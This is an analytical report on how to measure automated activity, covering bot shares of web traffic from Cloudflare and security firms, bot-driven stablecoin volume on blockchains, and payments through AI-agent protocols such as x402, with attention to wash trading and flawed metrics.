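Cloudflare publishes the bot share on its statistics site, Radar. By default, the chart on Cloudflare's *Traffic Worldwide* covers only HTML, the format for a web page's text and structure. Bots made 57.4% of HTML requests in the week to 5 June 2026, according to PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026). Across all file types, TechnologyChecker gives a bot share of 34.8% for June and 35.5% for the third quarter.

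The two measures differ because a browser that opens a page for a person also fetches its images, fonts and scripts, while a bot collecting only text can skip them. Suppose one person opens a page with nine such files, and a bot fetches only the text of three pages. The bot makes three of the four page requests (75%) but only three of the 13 total requests (23%). The person in this example generates ten times as many requests per page as the bot, but Cloudflare's June figures imply that humans generated only about two and a half times as many.

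The page measure is closer to a count of visits, since files such as fonts load without anyone choosing to load them. However, it leaves out agents that use an API, which lets programs exchange data directly, instead of web pages. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that at Stripe, agents already issue 70% of the commands used to access data through an API. If shopping agents moved from pages to APIs, the bot share of page requests could fall while agents bought more.

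The public chart has also changed. In December 2025, Belson described Radar's bot figures as covering all types of content. Cloudflare (2026) added a content-type filter on 20 May 2026, and two weeks later its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced the 57% figure. Someone who checked the chart in May and again in June could have seen the bot share rise from about 33% to 57%, although bots' share of all requests rose by only two points between those months.

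Prince said that bots had passed human traffic online for the first time, and sooner than he had predicted. Cloudflare's earlier figures contradict the claim that this was the first time. Belson reported that humans made about 43% of page requests at the start of 2025, so bots made about 57%, the same share as in June 2026. In early June 2025, the share from non-AI bots was 25 percentage points higher than the human share, so humans made at most 37.5% of page requests. By December the human share had risen to 47%. The comparison with June 2026 holds only if Cloudflare labelled requests the same way in both analyses.

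flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of choosing the page figure to promote Cloudflare's tools for charging crawlers. Whatever the motive, the 57% is accurate for web pages and wrong as a description of all traffic. Cloudflare does have a commercial interest in the distinction. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on 30 September, puts automated traffic at more than half of what reaches its customers' sites, without mentioning web pages, and goes on to offer site owners a way to charge for access.

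### What other firms see

Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. Imperva, which is owned by Thales, sells protection against bots, so it mostly sees traffic to its customers' websites and APIs. HUMAN Security, which sells fraud and bot detection, also measures its own customers' traffic. One of its executives told MediaPost, for *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), that about half of the traffic the company sees comes from machines.

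| Source | Traffic covered | Period | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, web pages | Page requests to customers' sites | Week to 5 June 2026 | 57.4% |
| Cloudflare, everything | All requests to customers' sites | July–September 2026 | 35.5% |
| Imperva | Customers who buy its protection | 2025 | 53% |
| HUMAN Security | Customers who buy its protection | 2025 | About 50% |

Cloudflare has the broadest view, with more than 20% of the web behind its network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Specialist security firms probably see a higher proportion of bots because companies with a bot problem are more likely to hire them. Rates of change are easier to compare than levels. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reports that automated traffic grew by 23.5% in 2025 and human traffic by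 3.1%. If bots ended with half of the total, their share rose by about 4.5 percentage points, from 45.5%. Imperva's figure for the bot share rose by two points over the same year, and the bot share of all requests on Cloudflare's network rose by 5.4 points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

National bot shares mostly reflect where the servers are. In June 2026, bots made 76.6% of requests from Singapore, 49.4% from the United States and 11.8% from Mexico, and TechnologyChecker notes that the countries with the highest shares are data centre hubs. A bot on a rented server in Singapore may well be working for someone in Mexico City. A government therefore can't learn much about how automated its own economy is from the bot share of traffic from its territory.

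### What the bots are doing

Most bot requests in Cloudflare's page figures are unrelated to AI. Belson attributes an average of 4.2% of page requests in 2025 to AI bots and another 4.5% to Googlebot, which gathers pages for both Google's search engine and AI training. The remaining bots made about half of all page requests at the start of the year and 44% in early December. Belson doesn't break this group down further. Cloudflare's description of bots in general, quoted in FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025), includes programs that check whether a site is working and programs that try stolen passwords.

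Cloudflare does sort AI crawlers by purpose. TechnologyChecker gives these shares for the third quarter of 2026, leaving a small remainder with no clear purpose:

| Purpose | What the crawler does | Share of AI-crawler requests |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Collects material for building AI models | 47.6% |
| Mixed | Combines purposes such as search and training | 38.9% |
| Search | Indexes pages for AI search | 8.3% |
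| User action | Opens pages in response to a user's question | 3.7% |

These are shares of a small part of web traffic. Just after the 57.4% figure, PPC Land reports that training crawlers made up 50.6% "of the total", which almost certainly means the total of AI crawlers' requests. If it meant all page requests, training crawlers would account for almost all bot requests, yet AI bots of all kinds made only 4.2% of page requests in 2025. The shares also depend on how Cloudflare classifies crawlers. When it relabelled its past data, training's share for August 2026 rose from 40% to 48% and search's fell from 16% to 8%.

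User action is the category closest to agents working for someone. It grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, and Belson found that its pattern closely matched that of ChatGPT-User, the program that opens pages when people ask ChatGPT questions. Requests from ChatGPT-User dipped between June and August, when many students were on holiday, so they seem to track use of the chatbot. If AI crawlers and Googlebot together still make about 9% of page requests, as they did in 2025, user action accounts for only about 0.3%. Most of those requests are probably made to answer questions rather than to buy something.

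Attacks and unwanted copying make up a larger share. For the median HUMAN customer in 2025, 18.2% of traffic consisted of attempts to scrape the site, or copy its prices, product lists or articles in bulk, up from 10% in 2022. Cloudflare blocked or otherwise intervened in 6% of the traffic on its much broader network, partly because of rules its customers had set.

Little of the blocked traffic appears to involve AI. Thales (2026) reports that the AI-driven requests it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day during 2025. But it blocked 17.2 trillion bot requests in total that year, or about 47 billion a day. If the two figures cover the same customers, even 25 million AI-driven requests made up only about 0.05% of the daily average.

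### Agent traffic and its small base

HUMAN Security reports that traffic from AI agents, including web browsers with built-in agents, grew by 7,851% in 2025, to almost 80 times its 2024 level, but notes that the 2024 base was very low. In December 2025, agents generated 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, compared with 74% for training crawlers and 24% for AI scrapers, which fetch fresh information such as prices and news for AI products.

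Agents made about 0.6% of AI-driven requests over the whole of 2025, or about 60 in every 10,000. That was 80 times the 2024 level, which on the same scale was less than one request.

The HUMAN executive told MediaPost that about 2% of all traffic the firm observed was agentic. That doesn't fit the firm's study, in which agentic traffic was 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. AI-driven traffic is only part of the automated half of the total, so the agentic share of all traffic must be less than 0.9%. The executive may have rounded up the 1.7% and applied it to all traffic instead of AI-driven traffic.

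HUMAN also sorted agent traffic in 2025 by the kind of page.

| Page | Share of agent traffic |
|---|---|
| Product and search pages | 77.0% |
| Account pages | 8.8% |
| Login | 5.0% |
| Content | 3.6% |
| Checkout | 2.3% |
| Other | 3.3% |

Of the 60 agent requests in every 10,000, one or two went to a checkout page. HUMAN interprets these checkout requests as purchases made without direct human involvement, but page requests aren't enough to show that, because an agent may fill in the order form and leave its user to press "pay".

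### Bots under false names

Breaking bot traffic down by company or purpose requires knowing which bot sent each request, and critics object that the names bots give make such estimates noisy. Counting by name can overstate or understate a company's traffic. HUMAN found that a significant portion of requests under the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from outside those companies' systems, so counting by name credits the companies with traffic they didn't send. Attackers use these names because many sites let well-known crawlers in.

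Counting bots by their declared names also misses traffic that companies send under other names. Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, made 20–25 million requests a day under its declared name and another 3–6 million under the name of an ordinary Chrome browser. On those figures, a count by name would have missed between 11% and 23% of the company's crawling. Such disguise is common. TechnologyChecker found that 78.6% of bot traffic claimed to come from Chrome, compared with 68.3% of human traffic.

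Detection firms say they don't rely only on the identity a visitor declares. HUMAN lists self-declared identity as a known limitation, adds signals from the infrastructure behind each request, and tells its customers to check behaviour as well. These checks help against crude impostors, but less against agents that use a real browser at a human pace. Osmonbekov reports that such agents routinely evade traditional filters, and that researchers at the University of Bamberg found detectors wrongly obstructing 7–15% of real traffic. The same detector can therefore miss bots and mistake people for them.

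Cloudflare's longer-term solution is to have agents sign their requests and to require each crawler to state its purpose. Signatures would identify declared agents much more reliably, but they will make growth harder to interpret during the changeover. Claude-User, which fetches pages for users of Anthropic's Claude, rose from less than 3.1% of verified-bot requests in May 2026 to 10.8% in June. TechnologyChecker suspects that the share rose only because Cloudflare had begun to verify the bot as Anthropic's. Similarly, the count of signed agents could rise because more agents are signing, even if the total number of agents stays the same.

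### Why requests are a poor guide to purchases

Even with perfect bot detection, traffic data would still only count requests, and the number of requests per purchase varies enormously. According to a news story reposted by intuitivefred888 (2026) as *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows*, a person might browse five websites before buying something, while an AI service might browse 5,000.

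Bots can account for a much larger share of web traffic than of purchases. Suppose 100 people each buy one item after opening one page on each of five sites. If one of them instead uses an AI service that opens 5,000 pages to find the item, the other 99 people make 495 page requests and bots account for 91% of the traffic. The service makes at most 1% of the purchases, and none if the customer still confirms the order. It could also open all 5,000 pages and buy nothing.

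In the third quarter of 2026, only 47% of requests from the crawlers Cloudflare tracks succeeded, and 37% ended in a refusal or a similar error, up from 14% a year earlier. A bot that tries again after each refusal adds to the traffic without getting a page.

An agent that only reads web pages can still determine what a person buys, so Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, went slightly too far when he told Osmonbekov that agents that aren't buying and selling aren't generating economic activity. But the number of pages an agent opens is a bad measure of its influence on purchases.

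Growth in bot visits to shopping sites is also poor evidence that agents are buying. These sites received 25.7% of verified crawlers' requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 23.1% in the first quarter and more than any other kind of site. TechnologyChecker says crawlers keep coming back because prices and stock levels change every day.

### The traffic worth tracking

The most useful web indicator would track agents that log in or reach a checkout. An agent needs an account or a payment form to spend someone's money at an ordinary online shop, whereas any crawler can read a product page. About 16% of the agent traffic HUMAN saw in 2025 was on account, login or checkout pages, so a firm like it already has the data for a monthly series.

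The series should count each visit by an agent as one session, so that an agent that reloads the checkout page ten times counts once. The denominator should be all checkout sessions at the same group of shops, because otherwise a firm that gains a large retailer as a customer could report growth that never happened. Ideally, the shops would also match each session to a completed order and record whether the customer had to approve it.

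Fraud needs to be counted separately from other bot traffic. In carding, criminals test stolen card numbers by attempting small purchases. Carding made up 0.37% of checkout traffic at HUMAN's median customer in 2025, but 10.7% at the 90th percentile, where a rise in automated checkouts could easily be a wave of card testing. HUMAN's researchers have seen someone use an AI agent for what looked very similar to carding. Over two sessions, the agent tried to add a card 11 times and to pay six times, then switched to redeeming loyalty points when the cards failed. This would have registered as a good deal of shopping in a count of checkout visits, but not in a count of completed card payments.

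## Blockchain volume moved by bots and smart contracts

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Unlike web traffic data, it records completed payments, with the amount, the time and the two addresses involved, but not whether a person approved them. In 2025, about $62 trillion in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, moved across public blockchains. *Stablecoin Payments* (Batra, Zevin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the data firm Allium, attributes about $50 trillion of that to bots, likely bots and internal transfers. It estimates that only $350–550 billion paid for goods and services.

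### Accounts, contracts and signatures

Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has two basic kinds of account. An ordinary account has a private key, a long secret number, and any person or program that holds the key can sign transactions from the account. The other kind, a smart contract, is a program stored on the blockchain at its own address. It can hold money, but it has no key and runs only when an ordinary account or another contract calls it. Every Ethereum transaction therefore starts with a signature from an ordinary account, even if it involves many contracts.

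A blockchain transaction's signature proves only that the signer had the private key. It looks the same whether a person approved the transaction in a wallet app or a script signed it.

The sender of a blockchain transaction normally pays a network fee, even if the transaction fails. Fees on Ethereum itself can be too high for small payments. Optimism and Base, two networks built on Ethereum, process transactions separately, post the results to Ethereum in batches and charge much less. Solana, a separate blockchain, also has low fees. Low fees let bots send large numbers of transactions that will probably achieve nothing.

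### One swap, six transfers

It is tempting to add up the money that contracts send, call it "contract-initiated volume" and treat it as automated. A simple invented example shows why this misleads. A woman wants to exchange $100 of USDC, one of the two largest stablecoins, for PYUSD, PayPal's stablecoin. She signs one transaction, which calls a router, a contract that finds a route through pools. A pool is a contract that holds two tokens and exchanges one for the other. The best route today goes through a third stablecoin, USDT. Ignoring fees, the ledger records these transfers:

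| Transfer | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her account | Router | 100 USDC |
| 2 | Router | First pool | 100 USDC |
| 3 | First pool | Router | 100 USDT |
| 4 | Router | Second pool | 100 USDT |
| 5 | Second pool | Router | 100 PYUSD |
| 6 | Router | Her account | 100 PYUSD |

The user approved the swap herself, so none of the volume was machine-initiated. But contracts sent five of the six transfers and $500 of the $600, so 83% of the volume looks contract-initiated. The six transfers would look exactly the same if a bot had signed instead.

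To count the swap once, an analyst can group the transfers by transaction and keep only the largest, which gives $100. Visa uses this rule on its public stablecoin dashboard. Cointelegraph's *Visa provides stablecoin analytics dashboard with noise filtered out* includes a shorter example from Visa's head of crypto, Cuy Sheffield. A direct swap of $100 between the same two coins adds $200 to raw volume, and Visa counts $100.

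Many transactions bundle several steps together. *The anatomy of stablecoin transactions* (Schär, Kosse and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), examined 141 million Ethereum transactions from 2025 that involved three stablecoins pegged to the dollar. About a third were complex bundles of this kind, and these contained nearly 60% of all transfers. If each simple transaction contains one transfer, a complex one averages about three. A few involved more than 1,000 steps.

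Counting only the largest transfer in each transaction understates volume when one transaction contains several real payments. If a company pays 50 contractors $1,000 each in a single transaction, this method counts only $1,000 of the $50,000.

### Newer kinds of account

ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard in use since 2023, makes signatures harder to interpret. Under it, a user signs an instruction instead of a transaction. A service called a bundler collects instructions from several users, packs them into one transaction and signs it with its own key. If ten people had each approved a payment, an analyst who looked only at the transaction's signer would attribute all ten to one program. Counting only the largest transfer in each transaction would also discard nine of the ten payments. Counting the instructions avoids both errors, because the contract that processes them logs each one separately.

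EIP-7702, part of an Ethereum upgrade in May 2025, lets an ordinary account use a contract's code while keeping its own key. The owner can then make several payments with one signature or have someone else pay the fee. The code can also accept a second key with a spending limit, so an owner could let an AI agent spend $50 a week without approving each payment. Those payments would be machine-initiated, but the ledger would show at most that the second key had signed them. The common shortcut of classifying any address that holds code as a contract also mislabels these accounts.

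### Ways of finding bots

A transaction's signature doesn't show whether a person or a bot sent it, so analysts look for signs of automation in the account's behaviour. Most of the bots they have found trade tokens, and many profit from the order in which transactions run. An arbitrage bot buys a token on one exchange and sells it for more on another. A liquidation bot repays part of a loan whose collateral has lost value, and takes some of the collateral at a discount. A sandwich bot buys a token just before someone else's purchase pushes up the price, then sells it just afterwards. The industry calls these profits maximal extractable value (MEV).

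The simplest test for automation is how often an address transacts. Visa excludes addresses that send more than 1,000 transactions or $10 million in 30 days. That transaction limit is about 33 a day, more than most people make. Among the top 100 addresses of one arbitrage service on Solana in October 2025, the median made 2,121 transactions, and the totals ranged from 5 to 6.7 million. A cut-off of 1,000 would catch more than half of these addresses but miss the least active. It would also catch an exchange's wallet that sends thousands of withdrawals at customers' request.

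Failure rates can identify bots that make many speculative attempts, but a transaction that achieves nothing can still be recorded as successful. A bot may call a contract to check prices, find no profitable trade and stop. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) found that on Optimism, 81% of transactions with no effect were recorded as successful, as were 67% on Base. People's transactions also fail, for example when a price moves too far before a swap goes through.

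A round trip, in which a trader buys a token on one exchange and sells it on another within a single transaction, is stronger evidence of automation because few people would find and complete such a trade by hand. In one Solana transaction, a bot exchanged 3.549 wrapped SOL, a form of Solana's own currency, for about 23,900 units of another token. It sold them on a second exchange for 3.561 wrapped SOL, a gain of about 0.3% before fees.

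Sandwiches are harder to identify, because a busy trader who buys and sells the same token will sometimes produce the pattern by accident. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, therefore label a bot as a sandwich attacker only if it has made at least 100 apparent sandwiches, at least 60% of them were profitable, and apparent sandwiches account for at least a quarter of its swaps. They studied trades on six blockchains that had some protection against such attacks. In the three years to June 2026, 8,631 bots made 28 million sandwiches on Solana. On Ethereum, seven bots made about 31,000. The researchers found no persistent attackers on two of the other blockchains.

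One operator may control hundreds of addresses. To help estimate the number of operators, analysts link addresses that received their first money from the same source or that pass tokens to each other. Heimbach and colleagues used token transfers to connect pairs of Solana wallets in which each wallet carried out half of a sandwich attack. But shared funding doesn't prove common control, because an exchange sends money to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet.

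### Recognising known bots on Solana

In *Demystifying Solana Bots*, Zheng, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested how well behaviour distinguishes different kinds of bot. They took 100 leading addresses from each of two services, SolanaMevBot and Trojan. SolanaMevBot specialises in arbitrage. Trojan, which customers use through the messaging app Telegram, can buy new tokens as soon as they launch or copy another trader's purchases. The 200 addresses made 44 million transactions in October 2025.

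The researchers measured how often each address transacted, how many transactions it made, how many succeeded, what it paid in fees and how many different tokens it handled per transaction. A clustering algorithm with no preset number of groups sorted similar addresses into four groups and left out 42 that fitted none of them. The daily rates below are converted from the study's per-second rates.

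| Main activity | Addresses | Transactions a day | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage across many exchanges | 33 | About 2,800 | Below 20% for most addresses |
| Arbitrage on a few exchanges | 11 | About 118,000 | Below 20% for most addresses |
| Arbitrage through a route-finding service | 12 | About 39,000 | 92% on average |
| Trading on Pump.fun, a site for launching tokens | 102 | About 85 | 99.5% on average |

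Two people then checked a sample by hand. Of 38 addresses from the three arbitrage groups, 37 made round trips, and all 15 from the Pump.fun group traded mostly in one direction on one exchange. The groups also matched the services well. Of the addresses that the algorithm assigned to a group, all 96 from Trojan were in the Pump.fun group, and 56 of the 62 from SolanaMevBot were in the arbitrage groups. The algorithm did not assign another 38 SolanaMevBot addresses to any group.

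The results were weaker on new addresses from February 2026. Zheng and colleagues assigned each one to the group of its five nearest neighbours in the October data. All 100 addresses from Axiom, a trading service that runs in a web browser, went into the Pump.fun group. Of 100 SolanaMevBot addresses, 47 went into an arbitrage group, 20 into the Pump.fun group and 33 into none. A detector built on the October groups would have missed more than half of the same service's arbitrage bots four months later.

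The sample contained no accounts known to belong to ordinary users, so the study can't show how often the method would misclassify a person as a bot. It also can't give the bots' share of all activity on Solana. The word "bot" is a problem too, because customers of services like Trojan can tap a button to make an individual trade, which means a person approved it. With about 85 transactions a day and almost no failures, some addresses in the Pump.fun group could belong to very active people using a fast tool.

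### Transactions that change nothing

Pahari and colleagues started from transactions instead of known bots. They searched Ethereum, Optimism and Base from September 2023 to July 2025 for transactions that ran a contract but, apart from the fee, changed no balances or stored data. These made up under 3% of transactions on Ethereum, 24% on Optimism and 37% on Base.

The difference comes largely from how bots look for trades. On Ethereum, bots can see many pending transactions and use services that test a trade and submit it only if it would work. On Optimism and Base, pending transactions are hidden and those services are largely missing, but fees are low. Bots therefore send many attempts in the hope that one finds a profitable trade.

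Their counts for arbitrage and liquidation bots make it possible to estimate a minimum machine share:

| Network | All transactions | Bots' successful trades | Bots' transactions with no effect | Bots' share of all transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 837 million | 1.7 million | 0.7 million | 0.3% |
| Optimism | 502 million | 4.3 million | 89 million | 19% |
| Base | 3,256 million | 14.5 million | 716 million | 22% |

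On Base, these bots made more than a fifth of all transactions, but only 2% of their recorded attempts produced a trade. Excluding all transactions that had no effect lowers the bots' share to 0.7%. Estimates of machine activity on Base could therefore differ by a factor of 30 depending on whether they count attempts or results.

Earlier methods found bots by first looking for successful arbitrage. Pahari and colleagues report that 27% of the no-effect transactions on Optimism and 41% on Base can't be tied to arbitrage or liquidation bots identified in this way. These make up about 7% of all transactions on Optimism and 16% on Base, and they could still have come from bots. On Base, eight contracts outside the known groups received about 72 million of these transactions, and more than 99% of the transactions sent to each contract changed nothing. Other no-effect transactions come from people's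 failed swaps and from scams such as address poisoning, in which a scammer puts a look-alike address into someone's payment history, hoping the person will copy it for a later payment.

Bot activity depends heavily on fees. An Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 made Optimism and Base much cheaper to use, and transactions with no effect made up about 40–50% of the daily total for much of the period that followed. The surge in bot transactions owed much to the lower fees, so it could have misled anyone using their number as an early sign of economic change.

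On Base, 28% of the bots were profitable after paying fees on both successful and failed trades, compared with 82% when only the fees on successful trades were counted.

### What the stablecoin filters remove

The best-known current series on transaction value is Visa's dashboard, which uses Allium's data. Nicolle (2024) reported its first results for April 2024. Sheffield's *Making sense of stablecoins* (2024), which Visa updated in July 2025, and Rolfe's *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion* give later pairs of raw and adjusted totals. McKinsey made a separate estimate with the data firm Artemis. Its *Stablecoins in payments* gives the raw total, and its *Stablecoins find their niche* gives the payments that remain after other transfers are removed.

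| Source | Period | Raw total | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, from Nicolle | April 2024 | $2.2 trillion | $149 billion | 7% |
| Visa, from Sheffield | 30 days, mid-2025 | $3.9 trillion | $818 billion | 21% |
| Visa, from Rolfe | 30 days, 2026 | $4.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 24% |
| Batra and colleagues, all activity kept | 2025 | $62 trillion | $4.2 trillion | 7% |
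| Batra and colleagues, payments only | 2025 | $62 trillion | $350–550 billion | Under 1% |
| McKinsey, payments only | 2025 | Up to $35 trillion | $390 billion | About 1% |

The volume that Visa removes doesn't measure machine activity. The current rules remove known bots and very active addresses, but also repeated transfers within a transaction, deposits to and withdrawals from exchanges, the creation and destruction of coins, and transfers through bridges, which move tokens between blockchains. A company treasurer who personally approves two payments of $6 million in a month would exceed the $10 million limit, while a script that pays one bill a week would pass the filter.

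Part of the rise in the share kept, from 7% to 24%, could come from changes in method, because Sheffield says Visa has adjusted the dashboard since its launch. Even around the launch, a different 30-day total in Cointelegraph's report implied a share of 10% rather than 7%. So the rise doesn't show that people are replacing bots.

BCG's study uses the same two limits as Visa and data from the same firm, but it counts much less volume. At the rate in Sheffield's 30-day figure, Visa's adjusted volume would reach about $10 trillion in a year, compared with BCG's $4.2 trillion for 2025. The rest of the method, including the choice of coins and the labels on addresses, must therefore have a large effect on the total.

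BCG first removed about $50 trillion that it attributed to bots, likely bots and internal transactions, then another $7.5 trillion of intermediate steps within transactions. Most of the remaining $4.2 trillion was not payments. Short-term investment and trading accounted for $1.5 trillion, transfers within exchanges for $700 billion, and flows between users and exchanges for about $500 billion. BCG could not clearly classify another $950 billion.

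McKinsey's estimate of $390 billion in payments falls within BCG's range. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Visa developed its filters with Allium, Artemis and the investment firm Castle Island Ventures. Central bankers reach a similar proportion. Ledger Insights' *BIS maps how $ stablecoins could drain emerging market savings* reports that roughly 1% of the raw value remains after a BIS paper's adjustments for bots, wash trading and transfers within exchanges.

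The raw totals agree less well. According to The Full FX's *BIS: Stablecoins Remain a Niche Market Despite Rapid Growth*, the BIS puts stablecoin volume in 2025 at $28 trillion, less than half of BCG's $62 trillion. Dividing one organisation's estimate of payments by another's raw total could halve or double the resulting share.

All these filters rely on guesses about who owns an address. In Austria, crypto firms must report the addresses they control to the authorities, and *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (Saggese, Sigmund and colleagues, 2026) uses that register to study 12 firms. Up to May 2025, $50.4 billion in stablecoins, Bitcoin and Ether moved through the firms' addresses, 41% of it between addresses of the same firm. The paper, co-written by staff of the Austrian central bank, warns that anyone using blockchain data alone would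 have mistaken this bookkeeping for economic activity. A register can't show which transfers software started, but regulators could ask firms to report that too.

### Filters that could hide AI agents

A series designed to remove bots is a poor measure of the growth of AI agents. An agent that makes 30 payments a day stays below Visa's limit of 1,000 in 30 days, so its payments can count as ordinary activity. If it starts making 40 a day, it exceeds the limit and its payments are removed. Adjusted volume could therefore fall because agents are buying more. Visa also labels transfers too small to be meaningful "dust", and these might include payments of a cent or less between agents.

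Raw volume has the opposite problem, because trading bots would move far more money than the agents. A billion agent payments a year at one cent each would total $10 million. BCG's raw total for stablecoin volume in 2025 averages about $170 billion a day, so a year of those payments would equal about five seconds of it.

A better series would exclude trading and cover payments for goods and services, including those made by agents. It would count each signed instruction once and separately report payments from addresses that software is known to control. Allium already tracks stablecoin payments and counted $482 billion through September 2026, up 45% from a year earlier, according to Whale Alert's *Stablecoin payments rise 45% to $482 billion* (2026). That growth includes people spending stablecoins with payment cards, so it isn't evidence of automation.

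### Arbitrage and the wider economy

Most of the identified automation on blockchains is arbitrage and related trading, so its volume is a poor measure of how far machines have taken over ordinary economic decisions. Arbitrage is useful because it keeps prices similar across exchanges, but it can move the same money many times a day, and its volume rises with price swings, new tokens and lower fees. Sandwich attacks are an even more misleading measure of output because the bots profit at the expense of the traders whose purchases they exploit. On Solana, these bots kept $345 million after fees over three years.

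The payment estimates set a rough ceiling on the share of payments that software makes with stablecoins. If software had started every stablecoin payment in BCG's 2025 estimate without anyone's approval, those payments would total at most $550 billion, less than 0.3% of the $200 trillion that BCG gives for payments worldwide. Adding the $950 billion that BCG couldn't classify would raise the share to 0.75%. McKinsey puts stablecoins' share of payments at 0.02%, mainly because it uses a world total roughly ten times as large.

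## Payments made through protocols built for AI agents

Since 2025, several companies have released payment protocols, shared rules that let an AI agent pay online without a card or a person at the checkout. The most widely used is x402, which settles in stablecoins on public blockchains, so outsiders can count its payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues counted 137 million x402 payments worth $44 million on the Base blockchain in about nine months (*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, 2026). More than half of that money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed group of wallets, and at most $20.3 million could have come from independent buyers.

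### From request to payment

Coinbase, a crypto exchange, launched the x402 protocol in May 2025. It is named after HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". Web servers send a numeric status code with each reply, such as 404 for a missing page. According to Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*, the web's engineers set 402 aside in 1997 for paid content, but fixed card fees made tiny payments uneconomic and the code went unused.

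Suppose an AI agent needs the text of a web page, and a data service sells it for one cent:

1. The agent's software asks the service's server for the text.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price in USDC and the address that should receive the money.
3. The software uses the key to the agent's wallet to sign an authorisation for a transfer of exactly that amount to exactly that address. It sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
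4. A facilitator checks the authorisation, posts the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server sends the text.

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes developers who fund an agent's wallet in advance and let it spend without approving each purchase. These payments are machine-initiated. Some wallets still ask a person to confirm payments, which CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* discusses as an obstacle. Payments that a person confirms count as human under the approval test, but they look the same on the ledger as machine-initiated ones.

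The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo launched in March 2026, also starts with a 402 reply. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security risks in agent commerce, describes two ways to pay under it. A charge pays for a single request. In a session, the agent sets money aside at the start, then signs a voucher for each use. The vouchers stay off the blockchain, so an agent could make 5,000 purchases in one session and leave only a handful of entries on the ledger. Dune, a blockchain data company that tracks both protocols, counts the entries, not the purchases. If agents moved from x402 to sessions, Dune's payment count would fall even if they kept buying as much.

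In its first few weeks, the Machine Payments Protocol settled about $25,000 in 115,000 transactions. Visa, which contributed to the protocol, puts the average payment on both this protocol and x402 at a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give averages of 22 cents for the Machine Payments Protocol and 14 cents for x402. The typical payment may well be a fraction of a cent, with a few large payments raising the average.

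### Why fake payments are cheap

A script can go through the same five steps as an AI agent. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study by the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, points out that scheduled jobs, load tests and ordinary automation leave the same record as an agent. The request and the reply never reach the blockchain, so the ledger doesn't show what the buyer received, if anything.

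Mistaking a script for an AI agent doesn't affect the overall machine share, since both start payments without human approval. Wash trading distorts it more, because a payment between two wallets with the same owner settles like any other and needs no approval, even though nobody has bought anything.

x402 makes wash trading unusually cheap, because the facilitator pays the network fee and the owner can collect the money again at the other end. Ling and colleagues traced the largest hub on Base, meaning the address that received the most payments, to an operator called lnpay. It received 31.6 million payments from 337 wallets that one funder had filled with $40 or $50 each. The hub took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it back to the funder. The operator was out of pocket by $6,917, or about a fiftieth of a cent per payment. lnpay advertises a payment gateway, and Ling and colleagues make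 no claim about its intentions or about whether real customers stand behind the payments.

Reproducing all 137 million payments would cost facilitators about $355,583 in network fees, based on a sample of 39 payments. The estimate falls to $142,996 with a larger sample of 612 payments spread across facilitators and months.

Operators also have reasons to raise the count. x402scan, a public index, ranks services by their number of completed transactions, and promoters of some crypto tokens cite x402 volume. Ling and colleagues call the count a Goodhart metric, after the rule that a measure stops being useful once people have a reason to push it up. The daily count fell by about 684,000, the largest sustained drop in the series, after Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026. Several large fleets of wallets shut down in the same weeks, so the researchers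 can't isolate the effect of the fee.

### 137 million payments on Base

Ling and colleagues studied the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. No label on the blockchain marks a payment as x402, so they set two conditions. The USDC contract must have logged a signed authorisation, and the transaction must come from one of 30 known facilitators. Two separately maintained lists, from Allium and x402scan, agree on 29 of the 30. Looser rules give far larger totals:

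| Rule | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer from any address that ever posted a signed payment | Not given | $42.3 billion |
| Every signed USDC payment | 140.3 million | $772.1 million |
| Signed payments from a known facilitator | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |

Counting only payments made through listed facilitators excludes just 2.5% of signed payments but 94% of their value, because people use the same kind of signature for large transfers unrelated to x402.

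Wash trading is hard to distinguish from real purchases. Analysts usually look for round-the-clock automation, identical amounts and wallets with a common source of money. AI agents making real purchases can show all three signs, since they run without breaks, pay a fixed price per request and often spend from wallets that one company funds for many customers. Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They grouped wallets that shared a dedicated funder or had improbably similar addresses, then sorted each payment into one of three tiers.

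| Tier | What the ledger shows | Payments | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the group | 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and payee belong to one group, from which some money leaves | 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | No link between payer and payee | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

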